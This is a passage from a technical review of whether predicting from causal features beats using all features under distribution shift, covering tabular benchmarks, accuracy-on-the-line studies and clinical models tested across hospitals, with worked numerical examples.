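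The other reason is that no subset of the features passes the test. This can happen because a cause is missing or because the outcome's mechanism differs between domains. The original method also assumes linear relationships, so a curved one can look as if it changes between domains even when it doesn't. With enough data, the test will also detect differences too small to matter for prediction, and Nastl and Hardt's income sample had 121,154 people.

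### What the algorithms found

ICP needs at least two large training domains and a manageable number of features, so it could run on only six tasks. On four of them (food stamps, income, College Scorecard and hospital readmission), it rejected every subset of features. It found no causes on voting and at least one on unemployment. PC and FCI ran on fourteen tasks. PC found causes in four of them and FCI in one.

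| Task | Method | Features returned as causes | Expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | ICP | Relationship to head of household | Neither |
| | | Worked last week | Effect |
| Unemployment | PC | Occupation | Arguably causal |
| | | Worked last week | Effect |
| Food stamps | PC | Presence and age of children | Arguably causal |
| | | Public health coverage | Neither |
| Income | PC | Age | Causal |
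| | | Weekly hours | Arguably causal |
| | | Occupation | Arguably causal |
| | | Employer insurance | Neither |
| Diabetes | PC, FCI | High blood pressure | Effect |

Some of these answers are clearly wrong. Nastl and Hardt's text gives PC's second cause of unemployment as the number of weeks worked in the past year, but their results table lists whether the person worked last week. Weeks worked are mostly a consequence of unemployment, and someone who worked last week is normally not unemployed by definition. They also tried a newer method called DAS on samples of 1,000 people from three tasks. It found no causes of diabetes or income, and the only cause of unemployment it found was being born in South Dakota.

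Models trained on the discovered features never did better than models trained on the arguably causal ones. Machlanski and colleagues consider discovery algorithms a poor choice because they are designed to reconstruct the relationships among all the variables rather than focus on the outcome. ICP does focus on the outcome, but it found causes in only one task. Kostin and colleagues think the training domains usually don't contain enough information to identify an invariant set, and give this as one reason why invariance methods often do worse than ordinary training.

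### Do the shift plots show that the labels are wrong?

Machlanski and colleagues base their main objection on plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix, which show a measure of concept shift for each feature. They chose three tasks with the largest accuracy gaps between causal and all features, and coloured the features by causal label. Many features labelled causal had some of the largest shifts, including place of birth and race for income, and age and difficulties with vision and cognition for public coverage. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or confounders are missing, since causal mechanisms should stay the same across domains.

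They add a simulation with the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is one causal feature and r stands for several features they call non-causal. In training, s is 1. In the new domain, it is either 1 or −1. The model with all features predicted better when s stayed at 1, and the model with only x predicted better when s became −1.

Suppose x and r are independent and have mean zero, b·r has variance B, and the noise has variance 1. In the new domain, the model with only x has an error of 1 + s²B, and the model with all features has an error of 1 + (1 − s)²B. Using only x is therefore better when s is below ½.

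The simulation correctly shows that dropping features can help when their relationship with the outcome weakens or reverses. But the equation generates y from r, so the features in r are causes too. Changing s changes the outcome's mechanism, which the minimax theorem assumes is fixed. A causal-parent predictor would use both x and r, and would fail when s became −1.

The argument from the plots has a similar gap. The theory says that the outcome's relationship to *all* its causes together stays the same, but its relationship to each cause separately can still change. Suppose 60% of foreign-born people with a degree have a high income, compared with 20% of those without, and being born in the US adds 10 percentage points in either case. In the old domain, half of each group has degrees, so 50% of the US-born and 40% of the foreign-born have a high income. If 75% of the foreign-born have degrees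 in the new domain and nothing else changes, both rates are 50%, and birthplace alone no longer predicts income.

| Share with a high income | Old domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| US-born | 50% | 50% |
| Foreign-born | 40% | 50% |

Place of birth predicts income in the old domain but not in the new one, even though it is a real cause, nothing is missing from the data, and the effect of each cause is unchanged. So a large shift in one feature's relationship with income isn't evidence that the feature was wrongly labeled causal. A small shift isn't evidence that a feature is useful either, because a coin flip is unrelated to income in every domain and so shows no shift.

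The plots also probably do not measure concept shift. They use the Fréchet dataset distance (FDD), which Gardner and colleagues introduced with TableShift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) describes running the data from both domains through a classifier and measuring how far apart the distributions of its intermediate representations are. Those representations depend only on the inputs, so the FDD is zero if the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, even if the outcome's dependence on them has reversed. If only the distribution of the inputs changes, the FDD is usually positive. It therefore mostly responds to covariate shift, under which causes should remain reliable.

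The numbers are hard to compare as well, because they depend on the scale of the classifier's internal values. This table sets the FDD for each full set of features beside the highest value marked on the axis of the single-feature plot:

| Task | All features together | Top of axis for single features |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.40 | 20 |
| Voting | 2.23 | 20 |
| Public coverage | 4.06 | 40 |
| Diabetes | 0.10 | 4,000 |
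| Hypertension | 0.04 | 60,000 |
| Unemployment | 13,389,513 | 100 |

Some of the large shifts for public coverage have a simpler explanation. The census survey counts people as disabled if they report any of several difficulties, including difficulty with hearing, vision or cognition. Since the models train on people without disabilities, nobody in the training data should have these three difficulties, which are among the eight causal features. These features are therefore constant in training and vary only in the new domain. They may well be real causes of public coverage, but no model could learn their effects from these data.

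A better test would be to train a separate model in each domain on the full causal set and compare the models' predictions for similar people, as Liu and colleagues did with all the features in their income data. If the predictions differed, the comparison alone would not show whether a feature was wrongly called causal, a cause was missing, or the mechanism had changed.

### Several errors at once

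Nastl and Hardt had already checked that no single misclassified feature explains their results, apart from the odd case of ASSISTments. But more than one error per task is likely. Suppose each label has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance of at most one error is then 85% for the seven features of the childhood lead task, 32% for the 23 features of the income task and 2% for the 54 features of the voting task.

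Labeling errors also come in groups, because many labels often rest on the same argument. For voting, Nastl and Hardt saw no obvious way in which particular party preferences and political opinions would affect whether somebody votes, so they left 18 features out of both causal sets. If strong opinions about abortion or gun control do bring people to the polls, many of those labels are wrong. Similar features also sometimes get different labels. For example, party identification is labeled arguably causal, but feeling closer to the Republican or Democratic party is not.

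The 500 random subsets were too few to rule out that several features were mislabelled at once. Relabelling them also cannot correct for a direct cause that the survey never measured, such as family wealth in the income task.

These uncertainties weaken the experiment as a test of the theorem, which assumes that the model uses the outcome's true causal parents. They are a weaker defense of causal feature selection as a practical method, because anyone building a model for a new state would have to rely on much the same research and algorithms, and would probably make similar mistakes.

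### Newer ways to identify causes

To avoid ICP's search through every subset, Godon and colleagues build a chain of simple rules, such as "age is above 40", and predict "yes" only if a case passes all of them. The method adds a rule only if the outcome is independent of the domain among the cases that rule rejects. It stops when the outcome is also independent of the domain among the remaining cases. This needs far fewer tests than ICP, and in simulations with 200 irrelevant features, it still found the right causes in 94% of runs. The method's guarantee assumes that the outcome follows such a chain of rules and that the domain doesn't affect it directly.

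Godon and colleagues then compared the method with an ordinary version that ignores domains, on six of the sixteen tasks. They used Nastl and Hardt's labels as the correct answers. The causal version selected more causal features than the ordinary one on four tasks and about as many on a fifth. Its error was never lower:

| Task | Ordinary rules | Causal version |
|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 19% | 19% |
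| Income | 27% | 32% |
| ASSISTments | 7% | 11% |
| College Scorecard | 8% | 11% |
| Hospital readmission | 38% | 46% |
| Health care use | 27% | 34% |

An error of 32% on income is about what a constant predictor would have. These figures don't measure performance in a new domain, because both domains were in the training data. The experts' causal labels are also in dispute, so agreement with them shows only that the method and the experts tend to choose the same features.

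*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for already-trained models. It replaces one feature's values with values from a reference domain, records the average change in the predictions, and repeats this for the other domains. The feature counts as causal if the average change is the same in every domain, and as spurious if it varies. The method needs at least three domains, and they must not all differ from the reference by the same amount.

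The method also assumes that the spurious features shift in distribution while the causes do not. This is a much stronger assumption than a stable mechanism. For a linear model, a feature's coefficient cancels out of the score, so the score depends only on how the feature's own distribution differs between domains. A real cause such as education would look spurious if some states had more graduates than others. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend the method for cases such as equipment that gives different readings at different sites.

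Vlontzos and colleagues tested their method on two real datasets, using domain knowledge to decide which features were causes. For bicycle rentals, 8 of the 12 features were causes, and the best versions of the method had a precision of 0.75 among their seven top-ranked features, compared with 0.67 expected from random ranking. They describe this as finding six of the eight causes, but six correct features out of seven would be a precision of 0.86. Temperature, one of the eight, also differed by 6 to 9 °C between the domains, which violates the method's assumption. For wine quality, 6 of the 11 features were causes, so random ranking would give a precision of 0.55, and the method's versions scored between 0.50 and 0.57.

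## Are there real shifts on which causal predictors win?

Some researchers attribute the good results of all-features predictors to the benchmarks, rather than to the models, the features or the kind of shift. They argue that the usual test domains leave most non-causal correlations intact, so a model that relies on those correlations loses little accuracy, and a causal predictor gains nothing by ignoring them.

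### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, John Miller and others reported a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which many image models were compared and those with higher accuracy in the training domain almost always had higher accuracy in the new domain. The relationship is close to a straight line on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations (84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, by Teney, Lin and colleagues, cites Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra's explanation that the trend appears when the same examples are about equally likely in both domains and a weaker model is rarely right on examples that a stronger model gets wrong.

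If models follow such a line, a causal predictor that is less accurate in the old domain because it drops features should also be less accurate in the new one. Gardner and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tabular tasks, where accuracy in the old domain and the change in the outcome's frequency almost completely determined accuracy in the new one.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the datasets are misspecified, though another possible conclusion is that harmful correlations are rare. Their concern is spurious correlations, which help a model in the training domain but can fail in a new one. For example, a model described in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) recognized collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them. Testing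 in a new domain can't reveal which models depend on such a correlation unless the correlation changes there in a way that harms them.

### How much must a correlation change?

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features. The basic requirement is that the correlation between those features and the label weakens or reverses enough that a model using it does worse than one that doesn't. An invented example shows how large that change may have to be.

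Suppose half of all people have a disease. Tests A and B each average 1 in sick people and −1 in healthy people, with independent normal noise of variance 1. In the new domain, test A is unchanged, but test B averages k in sick people and −k in healthy ones. A model predicts disease when A + uB is positive, so u is the weight it gives to test B. Its accuracy in the new domain is

Φ((1 + ku) / √(1 + u²)),

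where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. In the old domain k is 1, and the best weight is u = 1.

| Link between test B and the disease in the new domain | Accuracy with both tests (u = 1) | Accuracy with test A only (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (k = 1) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Weaker (k = 0.6) | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| Much weaker (k = 0.41) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Gone (k = 0) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
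| Reversed (k = −1) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

Test A alone predicts better only after the link has lost almost 60% of its strength, but the link doesn't have to reverse. If the tests average a and b in sick people instead of 1 and 1, the threshold is k = a/(a + √(a² + b²)), where k is the fraction of the link's strength that remains. This threshold is always below one half.

At k = 0.6, the model with u = 0.6 has the highest accuracy in the new domain, 87.8%. Raising u to 1 increases accuracy in the old domain from 91.5% to 92.1% but lowers it in the new one to 87.1%. The most accurate model in the old domain is therefore not the most accurate in the new one, but it still beats test A alone there by three points. So using every feature can still be the better choice on a dataset that departs from accuracy on the line.

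Both tests in the example are effects of the disease, but only test A is stable. A benchmark that penalizes spurious correlations similarly favours stable features, whether or not they are causes.

### Which datasets meet the condition?

Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. This fits a finding from the team behind the image benchmark NICO++, cited in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), that the shifts in earlier datasets covered only a narrow range. Salaudeen and colleagues did find a problem with spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments from news sites. For future benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

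The training domains matter as well as the test domain. ColoredMNIST is an artificial dataset of digits in which colour predicts the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) used a version with three domains, where the correlation between colour and label had the same direction in two and was reversed in the third. The baseline methods did well on the first two and badly on the third. Adding another domain with the original direction didn't fix this, but adding one with the reversed direction brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median. The earlier calculation for linear models would suggest this result, since ordinary training relies less on an unstable feature when it varies enough between the training domains.

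In some natural tabular shifts, such as the one between traffic accidents in California and Oregon, models depart from the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Methods designed for robustness still had no advantage in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, perhaps because missing variables were the larger problem.

A line fitted to accuracy on a whole test set can also hide failures within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of similar examples on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution did worse. They found such groups, some containing over half of the test set. Such a search favours examples that fit the pattern, so the size and coherence of the groups matter more than their existence. The finding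 is a reason to check accuracy by subgroup, but it doesn't mean that a model without the spurious features would be more accurate on the full test set.

### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

Teney et al. (2023) argue that earlier studies missed cases in which accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy under shift move in opposite directions. Their main example is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained image networks, using ten random seeds for each network and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

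They also trained groups of 24 final layers with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features. These models covered a wider range of accuracies, which made the pattern clearer. Up to a point, accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on shifted data rose together. Beyond that point, further gains on the training distribution came with losses on shifted data, as they do at k = 0.6 in the example.

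The same opposition appeared in four of five further datasets. In one of them, models predict the subject of a research paper from its abstract, and the shift is natural because the training and test papers come from different periods. In another, Waterbirds, the shift is artificial. The background, land or water, usually matches the type of bird in the training images, but in the test images each type appears equally often on both backgrounds. Models are scored by their accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background they classify worst.

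How researchers select models can hide this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the pattern disappeared. They warn that choosing models by accuracy in the training domain discards the ones that do best in other domains. A modeller with no outcomes from the new domain has no direct way to recognize those better models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, therefore regard a method as incomplete if it has no rule for selecting a model.

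The warning about selecting models by their accuracy in the training domain applies only partly to Nastl and Hardt's experiment. They chose each method's settings this way, so they may have missed better versions of both the all-features models and the causal ones. But they did this separately for each feature set, so they didn't discard the causal models for being less accurate in the training domain. Teney and colleagues compared training runs and methods, not causal and non-causal features, so their results don't show that causal features would win. The best methods on Camelyon17 add knowledge about the task and do better in both the training and test domains than any model in Teney and colleagues' experiment.

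### Light tunnels and gene experiments

Laboratory experiments come closer to meeting the conditions of the minimax theorem, because researchers can change one part of a system and leave the rest alone. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested a gene-deletion dataset for this reason. Deleting a gene overrides whatever normally controls its activity, which is a much more drastic change than moving a survey from one state to another.

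Kostin and colleagues used data from the Causal Chamber benchmark's light tunnel, a laboratory device with a light source, polarizing filters and sensors. The measurements are real, but the shifts are deliberate interventions on parts of the device. They trained models on three domains and tested them on a fourth, created by an intervention absent from the training data. They considered only feature sets that passed an invariance test across the training domains, and again used a few labelled outcomes from the new domain to choose among them.

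This design is useful for studying how to use partial causal knowledge, but it gives the procedure information that a predictor using only causal features normally lacks. Low error would therefore not show that predicting from causes works better than predicting from all features when no outcomes are available from the new domain.

In the gene experiment, Kostin and colleagues took the ten most highly expressed genes in a single-cell dataset and predicted the activity of one, chosen at random, from the other nine. The training data covered unmodified cells and three kinds of intervention. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, which they attribute to the many unmeasured influences on these genes, so they gave their procedure all 512 possible subsets of the nine genes as candidates. Because causal knowledge ruled out none of these subsets, any success would be evidence for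 the method of choosing among models, not for causal selection.

### Image benchmarks

Gains on ordinary image benchmarks are usually small. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) added its correction for spurious correlations to two standard methods. Average accuracy in new domains rose by 0.9 to 1.0 points on VLCS, 0.7 to 1.1 on PACS and 0.5 to 1.1 on OfficeHome.

Terra Incognita looks like a more promising test. It consists of wildlife photos from automatic cameras, and each camera location is a domain. The same paper's version of ordinary training with balanced data averaged only 48.0% accuracy, with a low of 36.2% at one location. For one pair of locations, Teney and colleagues reproduce a plot in which the two accuracies show no clear relationship. They attribute this to the training data, which allow many solutions and don't determine which will work at a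 new location. A causal method could therefore help, but so could any other method that adds useful knowledge about the task.

Larger gains appear when researchers build a correlation into the data. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) made the vertical position of chest X-rays correlate with the diagnosis during training. The accuracy of ordinary training fell from about 80% to 55.1% on one new source of X-rays. The best causal matching method was 8% more accurate on that source, but matching didn't help on another. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains over ordinary training only when the artificial correlation was extreme.

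### Recent claims of success on tables

The most interesting results on natural tabular shifts come from the feature-construction system in *CAFE*. The paper reports the share of performance retained and each domain's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GRFG is a rival method that constructs features without causal guidance.

| Task and shift | Original features, old → new | GRFG, old → new | CAFE, old → new |
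|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Ohio | 0.811 → 0.688 | 0.812 → 0.633 | 0.799 → 0.737 |
| Employment, California → Texas | 0.809 → 0.666 | 0.750 → 0.392 | 0.804 → 0.765 |
| Income, 2014 → 2018 | 0.688 → 0.597 | 0.757 → 0.371 | 0.789 → 0.721 |

In the first two rows, CAFE scores slightly lower than the original features in the home state but 5 and 10 points higher in the new state. Proponents of causal prediction expect this pattern, and the shifts are natural.

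However, CAFE favours direct and indirect causes when it constructs features but keeps every other feature available, including effects of the outcome, so it is not a causal-feature predictor. Its advantage may also come partly from adding constructed features, rather than from the focus on causes. To check this, *CAFE* compares causal grouping with random grouping. It reports gains of 5 to 12%, but only in aggregate over a selection of datasets, not for these three shifts.

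The baselines may also be weak. *CAFE* uses XGBoost with default settings as its main model, whereas Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings for each method. GRFG's scores of 0.371 and 0.392 may come from models that give everybody the majority answer. If F1 is averaged over the two classes, as elsewhere in the paper, such a model scores p/(1 + p), where p is the majority's share, so shares of 59% and 64% would produce GRFG's scores.

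*CAFE* also reports results on shifts constructed by adding random noise to the features. At the highest noise level, CAFE's performance fell by 22.1% and GRFG's by 58.7%. Noise added to a recorded cause after the outcome has occurred is measurement error, and it changes the outcome's relationship to the recorded cause, although the paper describes these shifts as preserving the causal mechanisms. For example, suppose Y := X + noise, where X has variance 1, and the new data record X with additional noise of variance 0.25. The best coefficient for the recorded X then falls from 1 to 0.8. The test is a useful measure of noise tolerance, but the minimax theorem doesn't cover it. When the researchers instead changed the outcome's mechanism, CAFE kept its advantage for small and moderate changes but lost it for the largest.

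A team that overlaps with CAFE's makes a similar claim for a method that selects features. In *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for feature sets with a low average error and little variation in error between training domains, which can be natural or constructed. They report better performance under shift than selection methods based on sparsity, decision trees or stability. But outperforming other selection methods doesn't show that dropping features is better than keeping them all.

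The stability measure can also rate a feature as stable when its relationship with the outcome reverses between domains, because the method trains a separate predictor in each domain. If the feature is positively correlated with the outcome in one domain and negatively correlated to the same extent in another, each predictor learns the right direction for its own domain and the errors are equal, but a single model for both domains could not use the feature. Malarkkan and colleagues also use scores from invariant causal prediction as soft guidance, which may count against such a feature but doesn't exclude it.

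### Who should choose the test domains?

The choice of benchmark can determine whether causal predictors win. If researchers keep only datasets in which correlations reverse, methods that ignore those correlations will win. This is a reasonable way to check that a method works as intended, but it doesn't show how often anyone would need it. If researchers instead split a survey by whatever variable it happens to record, such as region or type of insurance, they may miss the unusual changes that causal methods are meant to handle.

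The frequency of harmful shifts matters because protecting against them can lower accuracy when they don't occur. In the example with two tests, dropping test B lowers accuracy by 8 points when nothing changes and raises it by 34 when the test's link to the disease reverses. If these were the only two possibilities, dropping it would raise average accuracy only if the link reversed in more than 19% of new domains. If the link disappeared instead of reversing, that figure would be about 50%. Datasets chosen for their reversals or for convenience can't provide an estimate of how often these shifts occur.

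Nastl and Hardt call for real benchmarks on which causal methods succeed, which puts the burden of proof on those methods' proponents. Salaudeen and colleagues have a good reply about existing benchmarks, which is that a test without harmful shifts can't count against a method designed for them. But it is still fair to ask for such benchmarks from anyone who recommends dropping features. A modeller can use existing data to measure how much worse the predictions get without those features, while the benefit depends on a future shift that somebody has to show is likely.

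To answer this question, a study would have to fix its domains before training any models, use a shift that nobody designed, and compare the accuracy in the new domain of a model using only causes and an equally well-tuned model using all features. Outside medicine, the census results for CAFE come closest, but they support using causal knowledge to add features, not to remove the non-causal ones.

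## Do shift-stable clinical models hold up across hospitals?

Medicine looks like the most promising field for causal prediction. Hospitals differ in how doctors treat patients, which tests they order and what software records the results, but the human body works in much the same way everywhere. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their effect on blood pressure should be the same in every hospital. Patients who get them also die more often, because doctors give them to the sickest patients, but this association with death can change when a hospital changes its treatment policy.

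Four of Nastl and Hardt's sixteen tasks used hospital data, but these split patients by insurance, admission source or length of stay, not by hospital. The studies below mostly test models at hospitals that supplied no training data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. In 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) described this result and reported the same pattern in the project's data on 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died.

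Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their risk below average. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that they probably also notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner. This explanation came from the project's doctors, and nobody could check it against the data because the 46 features don't record intensive care or how long patients waited before seeking help.

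On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The team still chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the asthma pattern too, they could correct the weight for asthma by hand, while the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. Testing on held-out patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

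As a hypothetical example of how the pattern arises, suppose intensive care cuts the risk of death by three quarters, and 90% of patients with asthma receive it, compared with 10% of other patients.

| Patient | Risk without intensive care | Risk with intensive care | Risk in the hospital's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 10% | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 6.5% |

A model trained on these data would rate the patients with asthma as safer and recommend sending them home, where their risk is 20%.

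Asthma is a real cause of death in this example, so a causal-feature predictor would keep it and make the same mistake. The missing cause is intensive care. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, point out that if the data recorded intensive care, the risk of death given both asthma and intensive care would stay the same under any admission policy. Estimating that risk could still be hard, since few patients with asthma went without intensive care, and they may have been the mildest cases.

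Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing asthma from the model or letting an expert make its weight positive. If 10% of patients have asthma, removing it would make the model give everybody a risk of about 9%. The model would no longer rate patients with asthma as lower risk than others, but 9% is still less than half the true risk of a patient with asthma who is sent home. Caruana and colleagues suspect similar problems with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also appeared to lower the risk.

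### Graph surgery

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) proposes a way to deal with such policies before training a model. The modeller draws a causal graph, including any important unmeasured variables, and marks the mechanisms that are likely to differ between hospitals. The modeller can then use graph pruning, which looks for an invariant set of features, as in earlier sections. The alternative, graph surgery, keeps the features whose mechanisms may change but treats their values as set from outside, as in the earlier example with the drug and the blood test.

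Their example is diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which the data don't record, raises the risk of cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it:

- smoking → cancer
- smoking → aspirin (differs between hospitals)
- cancer → chest pain
- aspirin → chest pain

Aspirin use helps predict whether a patient smokes, but how well it does so depends on the hospital's prescribing policy. Using chest pain alone has the same problem, because aspirin affects the pain. The only invariant set of features is therefore the empty set, so a pruned model assigns every patient the same risk. A causal-feature predictor would do the same, because smoking, the only cause of cancer in the graph, is unrecorded.

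Surgery deletes the arrow from smoking to aspirin. The difference from an ordinary model is then a single factor:

- ordinary model: risk ∝ P(cancer | aspirin) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)
- surgery: risk ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The surgery model no longer treats aspirin as a sign of smoking, but it still takes into account that aspirin can hide pain.

For example, suppose that half of all patients smoke, and that 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain. With aspirin, these figures fall to 60% and 10%. At the training hospital, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers take aspirin. At the new hospital, 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers take it.

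| Patient | Ordinary model | Surgery | True risk at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, aspirin | 51% | 40% | 25% |
| Pain, no aspirin | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| No pain, aspirin | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| No pain, no aspirin | 1% | 3% | 4% |

The expected squared errors are:

| Predictor | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.071 | 0.084 |
| Surgery | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| Same risk for everybody | 0.090 | 0.090 |
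| Smoking only, if it were recorded | 0.084 | 0.084 |

Surgery does better than the causal-parent predictor (last row) at both hospitals without data on smoking, because it uses chest pain, an effect of cancer whose mechanism is stable. The ordinary model also does better than the constant predictor, even though the prescribing policy has reversed completely. If smoking were recorded, an ordinary model with all three features would be stable, because aspirin would then add no information about smoking.

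Surgery isn't always possible, because when there are hidden variables, the training data may not determine what would happen if somebody set a feature from outside. The method uses an existing algorithm to check this for every possible set of the remaining features, then keeps the usable model with the lowest error on validation data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that surgery works in every problem where pruning does and in some where pruning fails, and that it is minimax under certain conditions. When those conditions don't hold, it can do worse than predicting a constant, as in the blood-test example.

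The method also depends on the graph being right. A hospital policy that nobody thought to mark gets no protection.

### How well does surgery work on real data?

The 2018 paper's motivation is medical, but its experiment on real data involves predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather. Each of eight combinations of season and year served once as the new domain. The next table gives the average and the highest of the published mean squared errors for each method.

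| Method | Average error | Highest error | Tests with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 33.9 | 47.7 | 1 (tied) |
| Anchor regression | 33.5 | 46.7 | 5 (one tied) |
| Invariant feature set | 38.3 | 48.2 | 0 |
| Graph surgery | 34.7 | 54.8 | 3 |

Surgery had the highest worst-case error of the four, although it is designed mainly to keep that error low. The researchers didn't know the true graph for these data, so the one they proposed may have been wrong.

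The first hospital test, *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020), came two years later and predicted deaths among 24,787 intensive-care patients at three hospitals in one network. It learned the graph from the data with a version of FCI, the causal discovery algorithm described earlier. In this graph, ten variables were directly linked to death, but only age was a cause. Hidden causes, such as an underlying kidney problem, explained the other nine links.

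Subbaswamy and Saria compared three logistic regression models trained at Hospital 1. The first used all 18 features. The second was protected against all the possible shifts between hospitals indicated in the graph, which left seven features. The third was protected only against changes in the type of admission and the time of day of laboratory tests, which left 13. They reasoned that a model should respond to changes in physiology, which can reflect real differences in patients' condition or treatment, but not to changes in administrative habits.

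| Median AUROC | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Stable to all suspected shifts | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Stable to two chosen shifts | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The selectively stable model was slightly better than the all-features model at the two new hospitals. But the researchers had made up the time of the laboratory tests, linking morning tests to death at Hospital 1 and night tests to death at Hospital 3. Without the obvious control, an ordinary model trained on the 17 real features, we can't tell whether the method is better than just leaving out the made-up one. The researchers also learned the graph from all three hospitals' data, which a modeller preparing for an unknown hospital couldn't do.

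The second row is more informative. Protecting against every suspected shift lowered AUROC by 13 points at Hospital 2 and 8 at Hospital 3, even though the data contained a correlation designed to make the all-features model fail. A model using only age, the graph's only causal parent, would have had even less information to predict from.

### When the record system changes

Some of the largest failures of clinical models in hospitals come from changes in how software stores data. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital that replaced its record system in 2008. Heart rate was item 211 in the old system and item 220045 in the new one, so a model that relied on item 211 no longer received heart rate data after the switch.

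The researchers retrained their models every year on all earlier data and used them to predict deaths in the following year. They compared 181 raw measurements with 68 groups that experts had assembled by hand. For example, one group combined both heart-rate items into a single feature.

| Model | Largest AUROC drop, raw items | Largest AUROC drop, grouped by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
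| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Causal selection would not have prevented these drops. Heart rate means the same thing before and after 2008, but a modeller who had correctly chosen it as a stable feature would still have lost it. The experts' groupings solved most of the problem by giving each quantity one definition. Every model was also more accurate on average with the grouped features, so robustness did not reduce accuracy here.

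Consistent definitions aren't always enough, though. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes blood pressure prediction models trained on data from the same Boston hospital and tested on 1,060 patients from eICU, a database covering about 200 US hospitals. Even when the models used only features defined identically in both datasets, R² fell from 0.214 to −0.115, which is worse than predicting the average for everybody.

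### Which patients get tested

Doctors order more tests when they are worried about a patient, so the number and timing of tests help predict who will die. These features are easy to criticize on causal grounds because they depend on local habits. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that learns to treat an order for a lactate test as a warning sign. If the hospital starts testing more patients routinely, the order is no longer a useful warning.

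In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) measured how well such features transfer. The models used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital and tested them on later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals.

| Features | AUROC, same hospital later | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
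|---|---|---|
| Mostly latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Adding trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Adding timing and frequency of tests | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the patient's measurements helped everywhere. The timing and frequency of tests helped in Boston but made almost no difference elsewhere. When Pike weighted hospitals equally instead of patients, these features slightly but measurably worsened log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions.

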